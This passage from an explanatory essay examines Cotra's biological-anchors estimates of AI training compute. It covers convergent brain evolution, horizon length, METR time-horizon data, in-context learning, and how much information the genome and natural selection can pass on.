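Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined both stages. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chickens, mice and geckos. The pallium is a forebrain region that all vertebrates have, and in mammals it includes the neocortex. The team labeled newly formed neurons in chick embryos to see when each part of a circuit was built, and used gene activity to identify cell types. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives sensory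 signals, a second combines them and a third sends the result elsewhere. But in chickens and mice, these groups form in different orders and from different regions of the embryo. The team concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and converged on a similar function.

The other study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen other neurons' activity, were shared, but many types of excitatory neuron, which stimulate other neurons, had diverged.

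Both studies support independent evolution, but birds and mammals inherited the pallium and many inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor. A third study found that chickens, mice and humans also share stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop. Quanta Magazine reports that experts disagree about which side of the old debate the results favor. Similar sensory circuits in chickens and mice are also only indirect evidence about how crows came to use tools.

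Even if lineages evolved completely independently after they split, their successes would not show how lucky their common ancestor had been. If that ancestor had an extraordinarily rare kind of neuron, all its descendants would have inherited the benefit. Shulman and Bostrom give eyes as an example. Many groups of animals evolved eyes separately, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Favorable conditions on Earth could also have helped every lineage at once.

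Octopuses are the most useful case because their last common ancestor with people lived at least 560 million years ago, only about 40 million years after the start of Cotra's count. That ancestor was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. So octopuses are evidence that evolving fairly advanced animal intelligence from a worm's nervous system didn't require extreme luck, and that stretch of evolution includes most of the computation in the anchor.

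Shulman sees three ways to interpret this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of crows or octopuses and that of people. Or that ancestor may have had an unusually good basic design, which we observe only because we descend from it. We can't use convergence to distinguish between these, because no other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence.

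But that absence is weak evidence of a hard step, because once one species dominates the planet with its tools, it may prevent others from following. Other hominins, such as Neanderthals, existed until recently, and our species may have helped drive them extinct. Mills and colleagues add that most of the abilities behind human technology, including tool use, communication and learning from earlier generations, exist in other animals to some degree.

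A species also has to survive long enough to become intelligent, and observers exist only where one did. This selection effect can make catastrophes that end all life look rarer than they are. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* argues that the bias cancels out because long survival is also evidence that such catastrophes are rare, and concludes that the historical record is a reliable guide to their true rate. This is a reason not to add a large separate correction for disasters that Earth escaped, though the result does not extend to how hard it is to evolve intelligence.

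### How much to add, and for whom

A developer who wanted to repeat evolution from simple nervous systems should probably add between zero and two orders of magnitude for luck, which gives 1e41 to 1e43 FLOP. This range is a judgment, because no calculation can rule out a lucky early design or a single very unlikely step after the apes. Six orders of magnitude is possible, but the evidence from convergence and timing leaves few steps that could have required that much luck. The addition is also smaller than some of the likely savings, such as the four orders of magnitude that might be saved just by avoiding nature's oversized populations.

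Even if Earth was very lucky to produce humans, engineers would not have to rerun the whole path from worm to human on every attempt. Suppose that path had three equally long stages, and Earth had one chance in 100 of completing each, or one in a million overall. Engineers could save the result of each successful stage and retry only the next one. They would need about 100 attempts per stage, so the total would be about 100 times Earth's compute, or 1e43 FLOP, instead of the 1e47 FLOP needed to rerun the whole path each time. This works only if they can recognize a promising animal before it becomes intelligent, and it saves much less if all the luck was in one step.

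Engineers who do not repeat evolution have less reason to apply the correction, because a design that is very hard to find by blind search may be easy to copy. If the first neurons were a fluke, engineers already have a working substitute in artificial ones. If the design of the human brain was a fluke, they can study it and train models on what people have written.

AI progress is also evidence about how rare workable designs are, and the selection effect does not distort it in the same way, because people would exist whether or not they had built capable AI. If algorithms for intelligence were as rare as in Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario, we would not expect developers to have got as far as they have with 1e27 FLOP, unless nearly all the difficulty was in what they took from brains and human writing.

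## Estimating a training run that must find what evolution found

Evolution can affect a compute estimate even when the forecaster never adds up evolution's computation. Suppose developers train a brain-sized neural network by gradient descent, without simulating any animals. If the network has to acquire an ability that natural selection tested over whole lifetimes, each training trial may also have to last months or years. Four of Cotra's six anchors depend on the length of these trials. For the three based on brain-sized networks, lengthening the trials raises the estimate from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP.

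### A formula for training compute

Cotra calculates all four anchors from one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is the time needed to process three or four words, however fast the chips are.
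- H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. Epoch AI defines it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that convert the number of parameters into the number of trials. Cotra's worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many trials.

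F × H is therefore the compute for one trial, and K × P^α is the number of trials.

Horizon length varies widely between tasks. Someone balancing a pole on one hand finds out within a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a research summary from Epoch AI, puts the difference between these two tasks at up to eight orders of magnitude. Developers can average out a noisy score by running more trials at once, but this doesn't shorten a long horizon, because each trial still has to run until its result is known.

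For F, Cotra raised her estimate for the brain from 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, because she expected human-designed networks to be somewhat less efficient than brains. She based this adjustment partly on how other technologies compare with their natural counterparts. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Scott Alexander relayed in *Open Thread 422*, objected that comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, reveals little about machine learning in 2020. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

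To get from F to P, Cotra estimated how many operations per second ordinary networks perform for each parameter. Each parameter typically takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network processes an input, and 0.1 to 10 inputs a second should be enough to keep up with human speech and reactions. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which implies 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

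The number of trials is then

1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14

or about two per parameter. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, every second of horizon length adds 6.5e30 FLOP to the training run. Cotra divided the possible horizons into three bands and made each an anchor:

| Anchor | Range of horizons | Middle value | Formula with middle values | Median in Cotra's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP |
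| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2e35 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 FLOP | 1e38 FLOP |

The medians are lower than the simple products because Cotra combined probability distributions for the inputs, including K and α, instead of multiplying single values. (Epoch AI's summary lists 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long one, but the last column uses the figures from Cotra's report.) All the medians assume the algorithms of 2020.

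Horizon length matters far more than the exponent α. If the number of trials grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters (α = 1), and the formula is right for a model with 1e11 parameters, then a model with 3e14 parameters would need about five times as many trials as the formula gives. The horizon could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

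### Why a trial might last a year

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how much more experience neural networks need than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, needed 7,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years. She thought a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person before it could transform the economy, because it would keep being given tasks its training data did not cover.

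She doubted that researchers could write a learning rule that efficient by hand, since gradient descent had been used for decades without getting dramatically better at learning from few examples. The alternative was meta-learning, in which developers use an ordinary method such as gradient descent to find a network that has its own, better way of learning.

Evolution appears to have done something similar. It shaped brains that can learn skills their ancestors never needed. Dogs, for instance, learn over months to guide blind people or find drugs. Natural selection favored brains whose owners left more young, so the advantage of learning slightly better took much of a lifetime to show. Generations probably lasted months or years over the relevant part of evolutionary history, and Cotra used that length as her default estimate of how long it might take to tell which of two similar models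 learns better.

In her sketch of such a training run, many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, and training would favor whatever earned the most reward by the end. The model would have to run much faster than real time. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year would take about nine hours.

With year-long trials, the formula requires 6.5e14 years of experience. If the 1e11 people who have ever lived averaged 30 years each, that is about 200 times their combined experience. The training run would still use about three orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP. This plan keeps evolution's slow feedback but replaces its blind search with gradient descent.

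### Ways to shorten the horizon

The argument from generation times shows how long feedback took in evolution, but engineers may be able to get feedback faster, and Cotra listed several ways they might.

People can reward a step that they expect to help later. Adults do this when they praise a child for brushing its teeth, so the child doesn't have to learn from the state of its teeth decades later. A model can also imitate experts, which gives it an immediate target at every step. Long decisions often consist of short pieces of reasoning, so developers can train a model on the pieces, chain them together, and then train the model to reach the chain's conclusion directly. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and MuZero learned in roughly this way.

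Some skills also carry over from short tasks to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of addition from small numbers can add large ones. Other skills play out over a long time but are simple to learn. In Cotra's toy example, a simulated body has to learn to control its limbs, and then gets a reward for going left for 10,000 steps. Limb control is hard to learn but has a short horizon, and the only thing to learn over the long horizon is to go left, which takes few examples. OpenAI Five may be a real example. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but the program reached expert level with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat skills made up for mediocre strategy.

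If a model needs feedback at many timescales, the average horizon depends heavily on how training examples are divided among them. Cotra imagined ten timescales, each ten times as long as the one before, from one second to about 32 years. A fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest, the same share of what is left goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. Nobody knew which share was realistic, and several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute.

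Few experiments have tested the horizon's effect. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used a toy task in which a network labeled handwritten digits and immediately got a point for each correct answer. They deliberately blurred this feedback by giving earlier answers some of the credit for each point, over a window that they varied from 1 step to 256. A longer window raised the compute needed but hardly changed how fast the best model size grew with compute. This supports Cotra's decision to treat the horizon as a multiplier.

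The multiplier wasn't simply proportional to the horizon, though. The number of examples needed was the sum of a fixed part, which depended on the task, and a part that grew with the horizon:

examples needed = a + b × h

If a is 1,000 times b, going from a horizon of 1 step to 1,000 steps would only about double the training run, whereas Cotra's formula would make it 1,000 times larger. But the toy task gave a reward at every step. Many long tasks give only one, at the end, which could push the requirement back up.

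Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on several video games. For a given compute budget, the best networks were smaller than the best ones for language or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. That would leave more of the budget for experience. We would expect this if games have longer horizons, though the team noted that differences in network design might also explain it.

The formula has a deeper problem if long tasks don't follow regular scaling laws. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found scaling laws in the environments it tested but argues that they don't exist for arbitrary environments. There might then be no K and α that predict the compute for a task such as running a company.

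*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use horizon length for precise estimates. It is hard to measure, and using a task's natural horizon in the formula overestimates the compute if a model can learn mostly from shorter tasks. Even people learning to run a company probably get much of their useful feedback within hours or days. The summary suggests estimating the compute for each phase of training separately, with its own horizon. This fits how developers now train models better than a single value of H does.

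### A network as compact as the genome

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but has far fewer parameters. Evolution searched over genomes, which are much smaller than the brains that grow from them, and perhaps engineers could search a similarly small space. Cotra therefore set P to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome, and left for others the question of how much of it concerns the brain. She kept F at 1e16 and assumed a horizon of about five years, or 1.6e8 seconds. With one trial per parameter,

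1e16 × 1.6e8 × 7.5e8 ≈ 1e33 FLOP

With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model would need about 29 trials per parameter, and the total would be 3e34. The report's median is 3e33, between the two. All three figures are far below the long-horizon anchor's 1e38 because there are about 400,000 times fewer parameters to set, even though the trials last longer.

Cotra doubted that anyone could build such a compact network soon. Each parameter would have to control more than ten million operations per subjective second, compared with about 30 in her brain-sized network. Ordinary networks are popular partly because designers need little insight to build them. They provide many parameters and let training set the values. To make a few parameters control a whole brain's activity, designers would need to know how genes direct a brain's growth, or invent something equally good. If this were easy, she argued,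 researchers would already be doing it to save compute. Gradient descent might also fail on such a compact design, because a small change to one parameter would alter the whole network.

She found another reading more plausible, in which developers would train an ordinary, large network and use the genome only to guess how much of its training needs long trials. On this view, evolution's slow feedback had to determine only about a genome's worth of information, and a network can learn everything else from fast feedback. The slow part would then take about as much compute as in the calculation above, but nobody would have to design a genome-like network.

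### A test with a mouse-sized brain

Cotra looked for evidence that would already have appeared by 2020 if the genome anchor were right. She asked how much it should cost to train a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. People take a few hours to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one hour. Mice can learn fairly complex behavior, so she guessed that a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size might be enough, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. For an ordinary network, the formula gives

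3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

(The report prints 1e11 where the parameter count should be, but its answer of 2e25 is correct for 3e9.) At the 1e17 FLOP per dollar she assumed, 2e25 FLOP would cost about $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that plays new games.

If the genome anchor held, the bill should have been much smaller. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, so with one trial per parameter the sum is

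3,600 × 1e11 × 7.5e8 ≈ 3e23 FLOP

or $2.7 million. (Cotra printed $2.25 million.) Several companies could easily have paid that, and researchers had tried to build models that learn to learn, yet no model could master a new game in this way. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two costs were calculated with different rules. The $200 million estimate allows about 22 trials per parameter, while the $2.7 million estimate allows one. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in both calculations, the genome version takes 8e24 FLOP and costs nearly $80 million. An ordinary network of this size has only four times as many parameters as the genome has bytes, so the two hypotheses predict nearly the same cost. It was hardly more surprising that nobody had spent $80 million on the experiment than that nobody had spent $200 million.

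### Long tasks after short feedback

Developers since 2020 have mostly trained models in two stages rather than through anything like Cotra's years-long simulated episodes. They first train a network to predict the next token of text, which gives it feedback on every token. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Cotra had described much the same recipe for building a customer-service model, which would learn to predict text from the internet, then transcripts of calls, and then improve with people's ratings. She expected short-horizon training of this kind to automate more than 5 percent of economically valuable work, or at least make it much more efficient, but was unsure whether it could go much further.

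METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. To measure it, they timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and gave the same tasks to models.

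The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, had found the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, but it had not slowed by November.

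METR's time horizon and Cotra's horizon length measure different things. A time horizon is how long a person would take over a task that a finished model can do. The model itself usually takes less time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Horizon length is how much experience must pass during training before the developer knows whether a change to the model helped. A short horizon length can go with a long time horizon, just as someone who learned arithmetic from one-minute exercises can later spend a whole day on a company's accounts.

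The formula itself suggests that models did not learn 27-hour tasks mainly from 27-hour trials. Developers don't usually publish the size of their best models, so suppose that one has a trillion parameters and uses all of them on every token. It would perform about 1e13 FLOP per subjective second and need 6.8e12 trials. With each trial lasting 27 hours, or about 1e5 seconds,

1e13 × 1e5 × 6.8e12 ≈ 7e30 FLOP

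That is 7,000 times the largest known training run. A model with a tenth of the parameters would still need 1e29 FLOP. With feedback after every token (about a fifth of a subjective second), the trillion-parameter model would need about 1.4e25 FLOP, less than GPT-4 used. Either the formula is badly wrong for long tasks, or models learned most of what they needed from much faster feedback. Either way, the length of a task is a poor guide to the compute needed to learn it.

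Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the length of the tasks a model can do as roughly the same as the interval between feedback in its training. It argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and nobody thinks that is enough. But under that anchor, feedback at intervals of seconds or minutes might be enough to train a transformative model, even one that can do much longer tasks. Models that learned mostly from fast feedback and then completed day-long tasks are evidence for this.

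Alexander's argument against the long-horizon anchor is stronger. Most human projects take less than a year, or people can divide them into parts that do, so a series of workers who each stay for a few months can still finish a large one. If nobody needs to plan for years, there is less reason to train a model on years-long trials.

Reinforcement learning lengthens the feedback loop somewhat. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes a setup in which a model takes a series of actions, such as calls to other software, and gets a single score for success or failure at the end. The paper recommends adjusting the length of these attempts to the model's competence instead of always allowing the maximum. A formula with a fixed H leaves out savings like this one.

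METR's numbers need some caution. Long tasks are expensive to time, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the version it released that January, and estimated the rest. Moving to that version raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent, though the model had not changed. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If those ratios are right, the stretches of everyday research that models can handle are much shorter than METR's headline number, but still far longer than the few words at a time that make up most of their training.

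Models remain weak roughly where a long-horizon theory would predict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the proposals useful. However, this result can't separate the effects of vague goals from those of slow feedback. Researchers can judge a proposed evaluation in much less than a year, so the failure isn't direct evidence that models need year-long trials.

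### Is learning within a prompt what evolution selected for?

Cotra wanted long horizons mainly because she thought efficient learning might require them. Language models turned out to have a kind of learning, called in-context learning, that nobody trained them for directly. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt, a model can often do the next one, though none of its parameters change. A text contains many patterns particular to it, such as a character's way of speaking or an author's invented terms, so a model that picks them up from the earlier part will predict the rest better.

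In-context learning fits Cotra's definition of meta-learning because gradient descent has found a network that has its own way of learning. She knew of it in 2020 but thought GPT-3's version was too limited to count. GPT-3 mostly managed tasks that a person could do in under a minute from the description alone, so the examples in its prompt did not have to teach anything a person would find new.

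That objection is much weaker for the models of 2026. A programming task that takes a skilled person 27 hours usually involves finding out how unfamiliar software behaves, trying things and learning from failures. A model that completes such a task must use information it did not have at the start. It got this ability without training episodes anywhere near a generation long, which counts heavily against the idea that evolution's generation times set a minimum.

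But a model can succeed at METR's tasks through knowledge as well as learning. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents take fewer actions than people partly because they have to look up fewer things. The professionals METR times have about five years' experience on average, so they also start with a lot of knowledge, but a model has read far more than any of them. A 27-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can learn for 27 hours as efficiently as a person would.

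A closer test would start people and models on something equally unfamiliar to both and compare how much they improve per hour of experience. Cotra's video-game test was of this kind. Extending it to weeks or months would get closer to what she meant by learning a job. People's synapses keep changing as they work over such periods, but what a model learns in context disappears with the text in its prompt unless the model saves notes or its developers train it further.

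In-context learning is therefore the kind of ability that the long horizon was meant to produce, at least for tasks of hours or a few days, and developers got it from mostly short feedback. That makes the long-horizon anchor's 1e38 FLOP look much too high as a central estimate, although it is still unclear whether in-context learning can replace months of human learning on the job. The short-horizon figure of 1e31 FLOP may also be too high, because it assumes a network with 3e14 parameters, and models have reached their current abilities in training runs of 1e27 FLOP or less.

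The training text may already provide some of the slow feedback. A book on running a company contains lessons that took its author decades to learn, and a model can absorb them one token at a time. If so, evolution's long trials would matter most for abilities that people use but can't write down and that no program can score quickly.

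## Measuring what the genome and development pass on

Newborns inherit the results of evolution's search mainly through their genomes, and a human genome holds less data than a feature film. But the size of what a search finds is a very poor guide to how much computation the search took, so the genome's small size doesn't show that evolution's contribution could be replaced with little computation.

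### How much fits in a genome

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, or bases, so each position can hold at most 2 bits. A human genome has about 3 billion positions:

3e9 × 2 = 6e9 bits = 750 megabytes

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, treat this as the most a genome could hold and expect the true content to be far lower, because much of the sequence is more or less random. They cite an estimate that selection detectably affects less than 15 percent of the genome, or about 110 megabytes. Only part of that concerns the brain, and there is no good figure for how much. The genome's total content could also be higher than 110 megabytes, since the rest of the genome may hold a lot of information in positions where selection is too weak to detect individually.

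Recording a single bit about each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take at least 1e14 bits, or 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Recording which neurons connect would take more. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculates that picking one target out of 1e11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of 1e14 connections needs

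1e14 × 37 = 3.7e15 bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, can hold about 2e8 bits, far more than the roughly 90,000 needed for a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons. Evolution could therefore pass on almost all of the worm's wiring, and the wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next. For humans, evolution can pass on only rules for growing a brain, but such rules can be very short. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" is enough to wire a grid of any size, and a description of one module can serve for thousands of copies.

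Most of the connection strengths in an adult brain must therefore come from growth, chance and experience. By contrast, a language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, nearly 3,000 times as much as the genome.

### How fast selection can store information

Biologists have also tried to calculate how much information natural selection could have put into the genome in the time available. If each pair of parents has four offspring and selection alone decides which two survive to breed, it halves the possibilities, which amounts to one bit of information.

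The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) that animals had accumulated about 1e8 bits of genetic information, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. He measured information by how unlikely a result would be by chance, so a variant that starts in a share p of the population adds log₂(1/p) bits when it spreads to the whole population. His figure for the strength of selection, 0.199, works out to about 0.29 bits per generation (0.199 ÷ ln 2).

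Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. He counts information in bodies and behavior instead of in DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and over time all of them come to have blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. With N offspring per pair, his limit is

log₂(N/2) bits per generation

for all traits together. Four offspring give 1 bit and sixteen give 3. Worden supposes that brains got a tenth of a bit per generation over about 100 million generations:

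1e8 generations × 0.1 bits = 1e7 bits ≈ 1.25 megabytes

He treats this as an approximate upper limit on the design information in any animal's brain. The same reasoning implies that at most a few percent of the human brain's design has appeared since the brain began to expand rapidly about 2 million years ago. On this view, the expansion mostly added more circuits of existing kinds. Zador similarly sees no evidence that human brains use any basic principle that mouse brains lack. If they are right, evolution did most of the work of designing the human brain long before humans existed.

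In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky calculated that the whole genome can hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful content, but he advised readers not to cite the calculation. His own simulation of a sexually reproducing population didn't give this result. He had reasoned that copying errors damage about one base in 1e8 per generation, and that removing each harmful error eventually takes one death. One bit of selection per generation could then protect only about 1e8 bases.

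Sex is also why David MacKay's model allows much faster gains, up to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits. Suppose each of 1e8 positions is good or bad at random. The number of good positions then typically varies between individuals by about 5,000. If the worse half of the population dies, the survivors average about 4,000 more good positions than the whole population did. Sex then reshuffles their genes, which lets selection produce a nearly equal gain in the next generation.

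Worden objects that this works only if the benefits of different genes add together. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so its usefulness is closer to a product than a sum. The parts of an eye or a brain also have to fit together. The objection is a good reason to doubt that evolution kept up MacKay's rate for long, but it does not show that the limit is as low as one bit.

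Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit. They define information by comparing the likely outcomes of evolution with and without selection. The more selection narrows the range of outcomes, the more information it has stored. Their limit is

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the size of the population, k is 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents, and C measures how much individuals differ in fitness. For a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03,

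2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

Over a million generations, that would come to 6e8 bits, a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong, which is inefficient, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

The older limits are lower because they assume strong selection. If only the carriers of one variant can breed, that variant takes over in a single generation, but selection stores only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection can shift the odds at thousands of positions at once and store up to N bits per unit of C.

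The figures also measure somewhat different things. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticizes Kimura's definition because it can credit selection with more than one bit for choosing between two alternatives. If one animal in a thousand carries the variant that takes over, his formula gives 10 bits.

| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total over 1e8 generations |
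|---|---|---|
| Worden, brain only | 0.1 | 1.25 MB |
| Worden, all traits | about 1 | 12.5 MB |
| Hledík and colleagues' example | 600 | 7.5 GB |
| MacKay's model, genome of 1e8 bits | up to 10,000 | 125 GB |

The last two totals are far more than a human genome can hold, so if either rate is realistic, the genome's capacity matters more than the speed of selection. A reasonable guess for the size of the brain's inherited design is 1 to 100 megabytes, and even 100 megabytes is tiny compared with the information in the brain it helps to build.

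### A short answer can take a long search

A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, but there are about 1e77 possible keys. If testing one took a single operation, all 1e41 operations in the evolution anchor would test about one key in 1e36. If you learned after each guess whether the next bit was right, you could find the key in at most 256 guesses. That feedback would reduce the work by more than 70 orders of magnitude, even though the key is the same length.

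Natural selection falls somewhere between these two locks. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify. If it were useless until complete, only about one animal in a trillion would have it by chance. But if it could develop in ten useful stages of 4 bits each, one animal in 16 would already have the first stage. With a 2 percent advantage, each stage would take about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the whole organ would take about 1,300.

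The genome's small size is therefore no evidence of how much computation evolution's search took. Dividing 1e41 FLOP by Worden's 1e7 bits gives 1e34 FLOP per bit, but most of that computation took place in lineages accumulating their own designs, and a much smaller search might have found the same bits.

The genome anchor's estimate of 3e33 FLOP assumes that gradient descent could set each parameter in a genome-sized list in a few trials. This is a weakness, because the number of trials needed depends on the available feedback, which can't be inferred from the size of the genome.

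The genome's size is more relevant to how easily engineers could copy evolution's results. Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, apply the same small filters across a whole picture. The idea came partly from the visual cortex and takes very little code, but it means a network doesn't have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each corner of the picture. If neuroscientists understood more of the brain's wiring rules, engineers might be able to copy those too without repeating evolution's search.

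### What animals can do at birth

Zador argues that animals owe most of their behavior to the genome rather than to clever learning methods. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, colts can walk within hours of birth, and rats innately avoid the smell of fox urine. Some of his best evidence comes from deer mice, whose burrows differ in length and complexity between closely related species. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

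Being born competent is an evolutionary advantage. Zador compares a species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth with one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. All else being equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes too fast for genes to keep up, or when learners end up performing better as adults. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would still have to learn where the local ones are.

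Innate structure and learning often work together. Rats have brain cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place, and these appear the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to form a map of places with these cells is innate, but the rat learns the map itself. Zador thinks something similar may help children learn language quickly.

His argument is strongest for insects and other short-lived animals. People have an unusually long childhood, and the genome cannot contain a particular person's vocabulary or trade. But if people learn quickly because they inherit a good scaffold, an estimate based only on a lifetime's computation leaves out the evolutionary search that found that scaffold.

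Zador also argued that only a machine built much like a brain could match people's abilities. AI progress since 2019 counts against this, because language models have become very capable without being wired much like a brain.

### Putting a network through a bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between the small genome and the large brain a "genomic bottleneck". In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested whether a small file could specify a network that works before any training. They used a small neural network as the genome and a larger one as the brain.

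They gave every neuron in the larger network a label made of ones and zeros. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole larger network. To find a good genome, the team repeated a cycle:

1. Train the larger network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the genome network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as it can.
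3. Use the genome network to generate a new larger network, and start again from there.

After many cycles, they measured how well a freshly generated network did with no further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a normally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small color photos in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
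| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500 times | nearly full performance | full performance |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9 times | nearly full performance | full performance |

An untrained network with random connections gets about 10 percent on the first three tests, so the genome networks had captured most of what the larger networks needed.

But the generated networks did not learn any faster. On the photos, they started at a higher score, then improved along the same curve as a network that began from random connections. This matters because Cotra argued for long training trials on the grounds that evolution had found an efficient way to learn. The experiment shows how a genome might store skills, but not how it might store the ability to learn new ones. The team did not let the genome change the learning rule, but suggests this as a next step.

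The results on new tasks were mixed. A genome trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes. One trained on the photos helped with house numbers as much as copying the entire photo network did, although it had 92 times fewer parameters. Copying only the first layers through the genome worked better than copying them directly, but copying only the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch.

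The bottleneck also seemed to discourage odd solutions. Normally trained cheetahs often moved forward by tumbling or sliding on their backs, but the compressed ones ran conventionally and adapted faster when the team raised gravity by 50 percent. A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), found that generated connections kept a simple structure as a network learned more tasks, while directly trained connections for the latest tasks became much harder to compress.

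None of this measures how much computation evolution needed. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both the brain and the genome, and they updated the genome from what the trained network had learned, which natural selection cannot do. They achieved at most about 3,500-fold compression, whereas the human cortex would need 100,000-fold to a million-fold. The method might reach that, since the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but nobody has shown that it would still perform well at that level of compression.

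### Learning before there is anything to see

Development is a separate stage between the genome and experience. Growing neurons follow chemical signals to roughly the right places, and then activity in the circuits refines the connections. Much of that activity starts before the senses work.

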